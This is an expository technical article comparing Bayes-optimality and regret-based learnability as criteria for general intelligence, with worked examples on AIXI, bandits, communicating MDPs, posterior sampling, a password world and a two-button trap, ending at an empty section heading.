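# Bayes-optimality and regret-based learnability as criteria for general intelligence

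## The two standards and the terms they use

In the theory of artificial intelligence, a generally intelligent agent is one that pursues its goals effectively in a world it does not know at the start. Such an agent makes mistakes that an informed one would avoid, so a definition of "effectively" has to specify which mistakes count against it. Two mathematical standards differ on this. Under Bayes-optimality, an agent is intelligent if it collects as much reward as any agent could, on average, over a very broad range of possible worlds. Under regret-based learnability, it is intelligent if, in every world of a given class, it eventually does about as well as if it had known that world from the start.

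Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg based their account of machine intelligence on Bayes-optimality. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to), has been looking since 2018 for a definition based on regret. The two standards share most of their terms, and the same agents often meet both, but the standards differ on worlds where a single mistake can be permanent.

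### Agents, environments and value

At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action from a finite set and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all past actions, observations and rewards. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the history and the agent's latest action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each history, and its choices may be random. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) mostly treats an agent and its policy as the same thing, because only the policy matters to the theory. Much work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, assumes that the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. The general theory lets it depend on the whole history, so an early action can still have effects much later.

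*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a small example. In each round someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and sees how the coins fell either way. If the coins are fair, exactly one lands heads half the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If they are biased, another guess may be better, and an agent can learn this by counting the outcomes.

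Comparing policies takes a single number for a whole stream of rewards. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to get 0.9 at every step, and another that explores for 80 steps at an average reward of 0.2 and then gets 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first has about 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 steps the second is ahead, with 936 against 900. Which agent is better depends on how much the later rewards count, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes this: it is the weight of the next step's reward relative to this step's. The value of a policy π in an environment μ is its expected discounted reward,

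V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards and E is the average over everything that chance decides. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the value between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.42, and one that lies a hundred steps ahead for just over 0.004. Such an agent in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead. The quick agent has a value of about 0.9 whatever γ is. The explorer's value is 0.2 + 0.8γ⁸⁰, which comes to 0.21 at γ = 0.95 and 0.94 at γ = 0.999.

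### Doing best on average

An agent that does not know its environment can still have a list of candidates. The hypothesis class is the set of environments the agent might be in, and the prior w gives each hypothesis μ a probability w(μ) before the agent has observed anything. A prior is non-dogmatic if it gives every hypothesis in the class a probability above zero. (Leike uses "dogmatic prior" for something else, a prior that makes the agent afraid to depart from one particular policy. Such a prior can be non-dogmatic in the sense used here.)

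Mathematically, a prior over environments amounts to one more environment, the mixture ξ. Suppose that chance picks an environment with the probabilities w and puts the agent into it without telling the agent which one it is. The agent then faces a single environment whose forecasts are a weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts, and Bayes' rule adjusts the weights after each observation. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the hypotheses:

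V(π, ξ) = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ).

A Bayes-optimal policy is one that makes this number as high as possible.

The coin game illustrates such a policy. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.5 to fair coins and 0.5 to biased coins that each land heads nine times in ten. Fair coins give one head with probability 0.5 and two heads with probability 0.25, while biased coins give one head with probability 0.18 and two with probability 0.81. Under the mixture, one head has probability 0.34 and two heads 0.53, so the Bayes-optimal first guess is two. If exactly one head comes up, the probability that the coins are fair rises to about 0.74. One head is then slightly more likely than two on the next round (0.42 against 0.40), and the policy switches to guessing one. The game is unusually easy in one respect, because the agent sees the coins whatever it guesses. In other environments, an agent may have to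 give up reward to gain information, and a Bayes-optimal policy does so only when the later gain expected under the prior outweighs the loss.

A Bayes-optimal policy always exists if there are finitely many actions and observations, the rewards are bounded and the discount weights have a finite sum. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer for Kosoy's theory of agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part, proves this by first showing that the space of policies is compact, meaning that every infinite sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the space. This relies on the sets of actions and observations being finite. The primer then shows that value varies continuously from policy to policy. Two policies that agree for the first m steps can differ in value by at most γᵐ, because the discount weight on the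 remaining steps is no more than that. A continuous function on a compact space reaches its maximum, so every environment has a best policy, including the mixture, which is itself an environment. With infinitely many actions, a best policy may not exist. If the nth action gave a reward of 1 − 1/n, for example, there would always be a better action than the one chosen. Ties can leave several Bayes-optimal policies, but at least one is deterministic.

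All of this holds for any class of environments and any prior. For general intelligence the class should be as wide as possible, and Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. This includes random environments, since the probabilities of a coin toss are easy to compute even though the outcome is not. They know of no evidence that the physical universe falls outside the class. The environments outside it have no finite description, and most of them have little structure for an agent to learn.

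A universal prior gives positive weight to every computable environment, usually more to those with shorter programs. The standard choice makes w(μ) proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long gets 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 30 bits long. This formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. For example, nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

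AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal policy under a universal prior. No computer can run it, because no program can compute K. Theorists use it as an ideal to compare with agents that could exist.

### Regret, learnability and traps

Regret measures what an agent loses by not knowing its environment. It is the value of the best policy for the true environment minus the value the agent's own policy gets there:

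Reg(π, μ) = V*(μ) − V(π, μ),

where V*(μ) is the highest value that any policy attains in μ. With the biased coins, guessing two in every round has a value of 0.81 and guessing one has a value of 0.18, so an agent that always guesses one has a regret of 0.63.

Bayesian regret averages this quantity over the hypotheses, with the prior as weights:

BReg(π, w) = Σ w(μ) · Reg(π, μ).

An agent that always guesses two has no regret with the biased coins and a regret of 0.25 with the fair ones, which makes a Bayesian regret of 0.125 under the even prior. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that the policy that minimises Bayesian regret is the Bayes-optimal policy. This is because the best attainable values V*(μ) do not depend on what the agent does, so lowering the average regret is the same as raising the average value. The minimum regret can still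 be well above zero. Bayes-optimality requires only that no agent could do better with the same prior, so a Bayes-optimal agent can fail the second standard, which requires the regret itself to become small.

No agent can have zero regret in every environment of an interesting class, because learning takes time and the informed rival needs none. Learnability therefore concerns agents that look ever further ahead. A class is learnable if there is a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that for every environment μ in the class

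Reg(π_γ, μ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The same family must work in every environment in the class, though it may take longer in some than in others. If the best reward is 1, Legg and Hutter's explorer has a regret of 0.8(1 − γ⁸⁰), which falls from 0.79 at γ = 0.95 to 0.06 at γ = 0.999 and below 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. The quick agent's regret stays at 0.1 however patient it is, because it has settled for less than the best reward. A theorem connects the two standards by showing that if a class is learnable, a Bayes-optimal family with a non-dogmatic prior learns it.

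As γ approaches 1, the regret from a mistake that lowers rewards only temporarily shrinks to zero. A trap is an action that permanently loses a share of the attainable value, whatever the agent does later. If pressing a button lowers every reward from then on from 1 to 0.4, pressing it at the first step causes a regret of 0.6 at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.9999. A class can be unlearnable when the trap is a different action in different environments and the agent cannot tell those environments apart beforehand.

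A dead end is a trap only if some policy could have avoided it. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for the same environment, so an agent incurs no regret when the universe runs down whatever anyone does. For a fixed γ, whether something counts as a trap is also a matter of degree. A penalty that lasts ten thousand steps is effectively permanent for an agent that plans a hundred steps ahead, but brief and minor for one that plans ten million steps ahead.

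### Why the limit runs in the discount factor

A more familiar kind of limit is in elapsed time, where the discount factor γ is fixed and the agent must eventually behave optimally. Leike examines this criterion, called asymptotic optimality, and concedes its main weakness. It is a tail event, so behaviour over any finite number of steps has no bearing on whether an agent satisfies it, and the agent can be arbitrarily lazy in the meantime. Kosoy therefore insists on the limit in which γ approaches 1. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 earns nothing for its first 1,000 steps and acts perfectly afterwards, in an environment where it could have earned 1 at every step. The agent is asymptotically optimal even though it has lost more than 99.99 per cent of the discounted value it could have earned.

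When γ goes to 1 instead, the regret at each γ includes every loss from the first step on. Eighty steps of exploration matter less only because they are a smaller share of a longer future. Kosoy's essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares its definition with Leike's and notes that the two limits can disagree even about a single, fully known environment. Leike counts undiscounted rewards over the first m steps and requires the shortfall to grow more slowly than m, using the same policy for every m, whereas Kosoy allows the policy to depend on γ.

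The two definitions give different results in the following environment. The agent may save for as many steps as it chooses, earning nothing, and then collect a reward of 1 per step for the same number of steps, after which all rewards are 0. To maximize reward over the first m steps, it should save for half of them. A policy that saves for n steps earns only n in total, so its shortfall eventually grows in proportion to m, and a policy that saves forever earns nothing. No single policy therefore meets Leike's condition. Under Kosoy's definition, the agent can use the best saving time for each γ and so have no regret at any of them. A class with one member is always learnable in this sense, which is appropriate because there is nothing to learn.

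The drawback is that the designer has to know how far ahead the agent should look. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, constructs an algorithm whose parameters depend on the target discount, so it does not improve indefinitely if left running. A limit also gives no guarantee at any particular γ, and a real agent has a finite horizon. A regret bound helps such an agent because it sets an explicit ceiling on the regret at each γ. A ceiling of √(1 − γ), for example, would guarantee a regret of at most 0.01 at γ = 0.9999.

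### Where the contest comes from

Legg and Hutter began with informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and other experts, and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure, universal intelligence, is the average of an agent's values under the universal weights:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Legg and Hutter dropped discounting because they did not want a free parameter in their definition, and any fixed discount factor γ gives a horizon too short for some task. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe, for example, but not for chess. Instead, they admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Their measure builds on Hutter's earlier work, in which AIXI ranked highest in an ordering of agents by intelligence.

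One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows why they average performance over many worlds. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but in this game the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what one knows, even when they fail. The player who says no would have less regret in that one game. But the sensible player scores higher on an average that gives more weight to simple worlds, as long as games without the shooting outweigh games with it.

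The usefulness of the average depends on its weights, which depend on the choice of reference computer. Leike found this dependence severe enough to call the resulting notion of intelligence subjective. He compared eight notions of optimality, including regret, and left open which would make a good criterion for agents in general environments.

Kosoy also starts from AIXI. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an update of the programme Kosoy first described in 2018, objects that AIXI is optimal on average by definition but need not be optimal in any sense in any particular environment. People observe one universe, and an average over an ensemble does not explain why a Bayes-optimal agent should do well in that one. Guarantees for each hypothesis would also give learning a precise meaning. An agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, and a regret bound gives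 how quickly it can learn. Kosoy sees a further hint in the fact that people, whom evolution selected for gathering berries and running away from lions, turned out to be able to write code and design rockets.

The aim of the 2018 programme was therefore to find a regret bound strong and general enough to serve as the definition of general intelligence. Known bounds do not meet this standard. Kosoy observes that most of them either apply to tasks that restart at intervals or assume that the environment has no traps. The computable environments over which Hutter defined AIXI include many with traps.

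## Reversible worlds, where the two standards agree

An agent that can undo all its mistakes loses only time by exploring, and this loss matters little if the agent looks far enough ahead. In such worlds, a Bayes-optimal agent also meets the regret standard in the limit. The simplest examples are bandit problems, in which the agent pulls one of several levers at each step. The payout depends only on the lever pulled, so no pull affects what the levers pay later.

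### Two levers

Suppose that the left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, and that the player knows this. The right lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in a generous world and 0.1 in a stingy one. The player assigns the generous world a prior probability of 0.1. In either world, each pull of the worse lever yields 0.4 less on average than a pull of the better one.

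One simple policy is to pull the right lever five times, stay with it if it pays at least three times, and otherwise switch to the left lever for good. This trial leads to the wrong choice with probability 0.009 in either world. At γ = 0.99, the policy has a regret of 0.023 in the stingy world, mostly from the trial itself, and 0.003 in the generous world, where the trial loses no reward. As γ approaches 1, the five pulls become a negligible share of the future, but the risk of a wrong choice stays the same, so a more patient player should run a longer trial. With 21 pulls at γ = 0.999999, the regret in the stingy world is about 0.00001. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a similar policy to show that every class of bandits is learnable. In that policy, the player mostly pulls the lever with the best average so far and tries the others more and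 more rarely.

A Bayes-optimal player also takes the prior into account. Each win on the right lever multiplies the odds of the generous world by nine, and each loss divides them by nine. The left lever pays equally well in both worlds, so it gives no information, and a player who goes back to it never has a reason to leave it again. The best policy is therefore to pull the right lever until the odds fall too low. How low depends on γ:

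| γ | Bayes-optimal policy | Regret in the generous world | Regret in the stingy world | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | never try the right lever | 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | give up the right lever once losses outnumber wins | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 0.9999 | give it up once losses exceed wins by four | 0.00006 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The player starts to explore at γ ≈ 0.917, which corresponds to planning about 12 steps ahead. Below that, the generous world is too unlikely to justify even one trial. Never trying the right lever is then Bayes-optimal, although the player forgoes 0.4 per pull forever if the world is generous. At γ = 0.99 the Bayes-optimal policy gives up sooner than the five-pull trial, so it still does worse in the generous world, but its gain in the stingy world, which has nine times the weight, outweighs that loss.

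### The linking theorem

Both columns of regret in the table go to 0 along with the Bayesian regret, and this holds in general. Take a countable hypothesis class, meaning one whose members fit in a finite or infinite list, and a non-dogmatic prior w. Let π_γ be a family of policies. By the linking theorem, as γ → 1,

Reg(π_γ, μ) → 0 for every μ in the class if and only if BReg(π_γ, w) → 0.

One direction takes a single line. Regret is never negative, so each term of the sum that makes up the Bayesian regret is at most as large as the whole sum. Therefore w(μ) · Reg(π_γ, μ) ≤ BReg(π_γ, w), and dividing by the weight gives

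Reg(π_γ, μ) ≤ BReg(π_γ, w) / w(μ).

The weight w(μ) is a fixed positive number. If the Bayesian regret goes to 0, the regret in μ must do so too.

The other direction needs more care, because there may be infinitely many hypotheses and the agent may learn some much more slowly than others. Suppose the regret goes to 0 in every hypothesis, and we want a Bayesian regret below 0.01. Since the weights add up to 1, some finite number of hypotheses at the start of the list have a total weight of at least 0.995. The rest add at most 0.005 to the Bayesian regret, since no regret exceeds 1. Each hypothesis in the finite group has a regret below 0.005 once γ is close enough to 1. Because the group is finite, a single threshold for γ works for all of them, and above it the Bayesian regret is below 0.01. The same argument works for any tolerance.

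This explains why Bayes-optimal policies learn every learnable class. If a class is learnable, some family of policies learns it, and by the theorem that family's Bayesian regret goes to 0. The Bayes-optimal policy for each γ has the lowest Bayesian regret, so its Bayesian regret also goes to 0. By the other direction of the theorem, its regret then goes to 0 in every hypothesis. The argument doesn't depend on how the original family learns.

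Hutter proved an earlier version in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, for undiscounted rewards over m steps as m goes to infinity. He showed that if some policy succeeds throughout a class of environments, a Bayes-optimal policy does too, with no other assumption about the class. He also showed that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in one. Bayes-optimal policies are Pareto-optimal even in classes that no policy can learn.

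The theorem requires a countable class because no prior can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many hypotheses. Even one lever whose chance of paying out could be any real number between 0 and 1 makes the class uncountable. Hutter suggests keeping only the rational or computable probabilities, which come arbitrarily close to all the others. One can also replace the weights with a probability density, and most of his results still hold under mild conditions.

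A more serious limitation is the division by w(μ). A Bayesian regret of 0.001 guarantees regret of at most 0.1 in a world with prior weight 0.01. In a world with weight 0.001 or less, it guarantees nothing, since regret can never exceed 1. The bound is sometimes exact. At γ = 0.9, the lever player has a Bayesian regret of 0.04, and dividing by the generous world's weight of 0.1 gives the actual regret of 0.4. Under a universal prior, a world whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million, so guaranteeing regret below 0.01 there requires a Bayesian regret below about one in a hundred million.

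### Worlds in which the agent can always go back

In a bandit problem, the agent's actions do not change its situation. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states, which the agent's actions can change. The next state and the reward may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An MDP is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The agent can then recover from any action, so a communicating MDP contains no traps.

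Hutter sketches a simple way to learn such MDPs when the number of states is finite. An agent with a lifetime of m steps acts randomly for the first m^(2/3) steps, which is 10,000 steps out of a million. It then estimates the transition probabilities and follows the best policy for those estimates. Exploration takes up a fraction m^(−1/3) of the agent's lifetime. The error in the estimates shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of observations, so it is also of order m^(−1/3). Both losses vanish as m grows, so by Hutter's theorem a Bayes-optimal policy succeeds as well. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* extends learnability to finite communicating processes whose states the agent only partly observes.

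The loss in Hutter's argument is a constant times m^(−1/3), and the constant can be very large. For example, if getting from one state to another takes 19 correct choices in a row between two actions, the probability of making them all at random is 1 in 524,288.

Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure of how hard it is to get around. The diameter D of an MDP is the expected number of steps that the fastest policy takes from one state to another, for the pair of states where this number is largest:

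D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

An unlucky experiment may leave the agent in a bad part of the MDP, and getting back may take about D steps. It is therefore plausible that the diameter should appear in any regret bound. Auer and colleagues count the total reward that the agent loses over T steps compared with the best long-run average. Their algorithm, UCRL2, loses at most about

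D · S · √(A · T)

with high probability, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and the formula leaves out a constant and a logarithmic factor. They also proved that for every algorithm there are MDPs on which it loses at least about √(D · S · A · T). Since both expressions grow with the square root of T, the loss per step goes to 0.

UCRL2 keeps the set of MDPs that are statistically compatible with its observations so far. It picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. If the policy earns that reward in the real environment, it is nearly optimal. Otherwise, the observed rewards or transitions differ from the MDP's predictions, which helps rule that MDP out. The algorithm chooses again once the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled.

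For 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 20, ignoring constants and logarithms, the lower bound allows the loss per step to fall to 0.1 after 200,000 steps, but the upper bound guarantees this only after 40 million. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) closed the gap up to logarithmic factors, with an upper bound of order √(S · A · D · T). However, its proof covers only runs above a minimum length, which grows with the 24th power of the diameter and exceeds 10^60 steps in this example.

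For a single fixed MDP, regret can eventually grow much more slowly. If the best achievable average reward exceeds the second-best by a gap g, UCRL2's expected regret is at most of order D² · S² · A · log T / g. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that the smallest possible factor multiplying log T is at most 16 · D³/g² times the number of state-action pairs. This factor is finite in every communicating MDP but grows without limit as the gap narrows or the diameter increases.

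### Posterior sampling

Computing a Bayes-optimal policy is usually infeasible, since the agent would have to plan for everything it might learn. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that some priors, such as those over MDPs with few states, allow a good approximation in polynomial time, but only if the MDPs are communicating. Without that assumption, the approximation is NP-hard even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

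Posterior sampling is a way to use a prior that takes much less computation than Bayes-optimal planning. William Thompson proposed the idea for bandits in 1933. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, gave the first regret bound for it in MDPs, for tasks that restart at fixed intervals called episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one MDP at random according to its current probabilities. It computes the best policy for that MDP and follows it until the episode ends, then updates its probabilities using what it has seen.

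Such an agent is not Bayes-optimal. In the lever game, it draws the generous world in one episode out of ten and then tries the right lever, even at discount factors where a Bayes-optimal player never would. If an episode is a single pull, one win raises the probability of the generous world to 0.5, and one loss lowers it to about 0.01.

Given the history, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same probability distribution, so the best attainable value is the same on average in both. The agent's expected regret therefore equals its expected disappointment, where disappointment is the difference between what its policy would earn in the sampled MDP and what it earns in the true one. In the lever game, both are 0.072 for the first pull. The agent chooses the wrong lever if it draws the generous world when it is in the stingy one, or the reverse. Each case has a probability of 0.09 and lowers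 the average reward by 0.4, so the expected regret is 2 × 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.072. Disappointment arises only in the first case, where the agent expects 0.9 but gets 0.1 on average, so the expected disappointment is 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072. An agent cannot keep being disappointed for long, because every disappointment is evidence against the MDP it drew.

Osband and colleagues obtained a Bayesian regret bound of order τ · S · √(A · T), again omitting logarithms, for episodes of length τ and any prior over MDPs with S states and A actions. They point out that it also limits the regret in each MDP that has a positive prior probability. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) stresses that an algorithm whose guarantee holds only on average may still learn slowly in some hard MDPs. The linking theorem reconciles the two statements, because it bounds the regret in each MDP by the Bayesian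 regret divided by that MDP's prior probability. For an unlikely MDP, this bound may be very weak.

Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that posterior sampling is as efficient as possible, up to logarithmic factors, which had been an open question for 13 years. Over K episodes of H steps, its Bayesian regret is of order √(S · A · H³ · K), plus a term that hardly grows with K. No algorithm can improve on this rate for the hardest priors. The earlier bound was larger by a factor of √S. Sharper analyses had assumed, for example, that what the agent learns about one state gives it no information about the others. Goo and Hong allow any correlations, which is important for an agent that should apply regularities from one part of the world to another.

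A general agent cannot assume that its environment will reset. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) have the agent sample a new MDP from its posterior with probability 1 − γ at each step, so it keeps each one for 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. The agent also uses γ as its discount factor when planning. If γ is fixed, the regret per step does not go to 0, so γ must increase with the total number of steps, T. Xu and colleagues set 1 − γ = √(S · A/T), which gives γ = 0.99 for 10 states, 10 actions and a million steps. They assume that the prior includes only MDPs in which the agent can move freely among all the states that matter in the long run. They consider this the most general class of MDPs for which a finite-time regret bound is plausible. Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, also works in some environments that are not MDPs.

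### The password world

All these bounds depend on the number of states. A general agent should do better, because a world with many states can still follow simple rules. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers a bound that depends on the environment's Kolmogorov complexity K instead. The bound would be a polynomial in K and the diameter D, multiplied by a power of the horizon low enough that the regret per step vanishes. This seems reasonable because K measures how much there is to learn. Russo and Van Roy had already found that regret in bandit problems grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, which is the average number of bits the agent is missing.

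Kosoy's counterexample is a terminal with two keys, 0 and 1, and a secret password of n digits. The state is the string the agent has typed so far. If the agent completes the correct password, it enters a success state, where one key lets it stay and the other restarts the game. If it completes a wrong password, it returns to the empty string. The success state gives a reward of 1 at each step, and all other states give 0.

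No action in this world is a trap, since a wrong entry wastes only the time it takes to type. The diameter is 2n − 1, because in the worst case the agent has just typed a wrong first digit and has to complete a wrong password before it can enter the right one. The description is also short, with n bits for the password and a small fixed number for the rules. But a wrong entry rules out only that password, so an agent that does not know the right one can only try passwords one after another.

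With n = 20, the diameter is 39 and there are 1,048,576 possible passwords. An agent that knows the password reaches the success state in 20 steps. One that doesn't needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million steps. At γ = 0.9999, it has time for roughly 500 attempts within its horizon, and its regret, averaged over the passwords, is above 0.99. The average regret is still 0.95 for an agent that plans a million steps ahead, and falls just below 0.1 for one that plans a hundred million steps ahead.

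The class is still learnable. So is the class of all passwords of all lengths, because for each password the regret goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. But no single γ makes the regret small for every password, because however far ahead the agent looks, some passwords are short enough to type quickly but too long to find in time. A class can therefore be learnable in the limit even when learning is too slow to be useful.

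The example also rules out the bound that Kosoy considered. Since K and D are both roughly proportional to n, such a bound would make the regret small once the horizon exceeded some fixed power of n. If that power were ten, the horizon for a password of 100 binary digits would be 10^20 steps, enough for 10^18 attempts. There are more than 10^30 such passwords, so the agent would almost certainly still be searching. With a higher power, the bound would still fail for long enough passwords, because 2^n eventually outgrows every polynomial in n.

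The password world doesn't contradict the bounds of Auer and colleagues, because those bounds grow with the number of states and the password world has 2^n of them. Their lower bound comes from a similar construction, which joins many copies of a small MDP into a tree and makes one action in one copy slightly better than all the others. The learner has to test the actions in every copy to find it.

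*Entropic Regret I*, an essay in Kosoy's programme, derives a regret bound for deterministic worlds without traps that depends on both the prior's entropy and a quantity called the prediction dimension. This is the length of the longest series of questions about the world in which the earlier answers never settle the next one. For a password of 20 binary digits, the entropy is 20 bits, but the prediction dimension is 1,048,575, because after each wrong entry the result of the next one remains open until only one password is left. An agent that could ask about one digit at a time would need only 20 questions. How fast an agent can learn therefore depends on both how much it does not know and which questions its actions allow it to ask.

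Password worlds have non-negligible weight under a simplicity prior because each extra binary digit halves the weight of a single password but doubles the number of passwords. All the 20-digit passwords together therefore have about as much weight as a world with the same rules and no password to specify. As a result, the Bayesian regret of an agent with a universal prior stays high until the agent looks far enough ahead to search through the passwords.

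For an agent that plans 10,000 steps ahead, the same behaviour can meet one standard and fail the other. If all passwords are equally likely, trying a new one each time is Bayes-optimal, but its regret is close to the maximum because an agent that knew the password would type it at once. Kosoy attributes this to the conventional definition of regret, and has proposed comparing the agent with one that knows the structure of its world but not the random details.

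## Two buttons, one of them fatal

In the password world, an agent that looks far enough ahead eventually finds the password, but Kosoy has a smaller example in which looking further ahead doesn't help. A panel has two buttons, A and B. One leads to Heaven, where every reward from then on is 1, and the other to Hell, where every reward is 0. The agent cannot find out which is which without pressing one, and if it has pressed neither after a minute, it goes to Hell.

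Call the world X if A is the good button and Y if B is. The agent gains nothing by waiting, so suppose that it presses a button at the first step. Its policy then comes down to a single number, the probability q of pressing A. The best policy for each world presses the good button and has a value of 1, so

Reg(π, X) = 1 − q and Reg(π, Y) = q.

The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger one is always at least 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if the agent is equally likely to press either button first. Neither regret depends on the discount factor γ, because the first press settles all later rewards. Learnability allows a different q for each γ, but q would have to approach 1 for the regret in X to vanish and 0 for the regret in Y to vanish. The class containing X and Y is therefore unlearnable.

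The one-minute limit only removes a third option, staying at the panel forever. If the agent could do that for a reward of c per step, its regret would be 1 − c in both worlds. For c = 0.8, this is better than tossing a coin, but the regret is still 0.2 at every γ.

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced AIXI, Hutter let the agent's first output decide between heaven and hell, and concluded that no single policy can come close to the best possible reward in every environment. Kosoy later gave a version in which the agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but taking action b even once leads to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. The agent has many steps in which to learn, and its first action reveals which environment it is in, but if that action is the wrong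 one, it can never earn reward again.

### Larger classes

A family of policies that learns a class also learns every subset of it, so no class that contains both X and Y is learnable. Both worlds have very short programs, so the class of all computable environments contains them and is unlearnable too. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a similar pair of worlds to conclude that AIXI has no regret bound over that class.

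The problem remains when regret is averaged with a universal prior. X and Y contribute w(X)(1 − q) + w(Y)q to the Bayesian regret, and this sum is never less than the smaller weight. If the shortest program for each is 20 bits long, their contribution is at least about one in a million at every γ. Other worlds with traps add to the regret.

Each of the two worlds is learnable by itself, as is any class with one member. There is therefore no largest learnable class, because it would have to contain both worlds. Requiring learnability means excluding at least one of them, and Kosoy remarks that symmetry would require excluding both, since nothing favours either.

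*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subsets are. Every unlearnable countable class therefore contains a finite set of worlds that no agent can learn together, but it may not contain an unlearnable pair. Suppose there are three buttons and three worlds, each world having a different single fatal button. Any two of these worlds form a learnable class, because one button is safe in both. With all three worlds, the probabilities of pressing the buttons add up to 1, so the agent presses some button with probability at least 1/3. Its regret is at least 1/3 in the world where that button is fatal.

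Excluding every world with a trap would restore learnability in many cases, but the remaining worlds would leave out much of ordinary life. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives jumping off a cliff as an example of a trap. It also points out that other agents have memories, so a world that contains them is irreversible unless something can erase what they remember.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the two-button problem to explain why every regret guarantee for MDPs needs some restrictive assumption. An untried action might lead to paradise, so the agent cannot ignore it, but it might also lead to disaster, so the agent cannot risk it. Some researchers give the agent prior knowledge of what is safe or let it ask for help, instead of assuming that it can recover from any error.

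### What a Bayes-optimal agent does

A Bayes-optimal agent has no difficulty with the two buttons. If it gives X the probability p, its Bayesian regret is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

This is a straight line in q, so the lowest value lies at one end. The agent should press the likelier button, which leaves a Bayesian regret of min(p, 1 − p). For p = 0.9, some of the possible policies compare as follows:

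| Policy | Regret in X | Regret in Y | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| press A | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| press A with probability 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| press B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Pressing A is Bayes-optimal, yet it has the highest possible regret in Y. The bound from the linking theorem is exact here, since dividing the Bayesian regret of 0.1 by Y's weight of 0.1 gives 1. In the lever game, a more patient player would have tried the other lever and lowered this regret, but patience makes no difference at the panel. An agent that cares most about its worst case would toss the coin, which has five times the Bayesian regret of pressing A.

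The second row is posterior sampling, which relies on learning from outcomes worse than the agent expected. Here a single such outcome shows conclusively which button is fatal, but the agent is dead and can't use that evidence.

It seems harsh to call the agent in the first row unintelligent when it ends up in Y, because no agent with the same information could have made a better choice. Hutter wrote of his own example that one shouldn't blame somebody too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information. He proposed counting how often the agent decides differently from an informed agent with the same history. Pressing the fatal button then counts as one wrong decision instead of the loss of all future reward.

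This standard is fairer to an unlucky agent, but it is too generous. Plaut and colleagues object that under such standards, an agent in Hell counts as successful because all its remaining actions are equally good. At the panel, no policy can make more than one wrong decision, so the proportion of wrong decisions goes to 0 for every policy, including one that presses B when A is nine times as likely to be the good button.

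### A safe inspection

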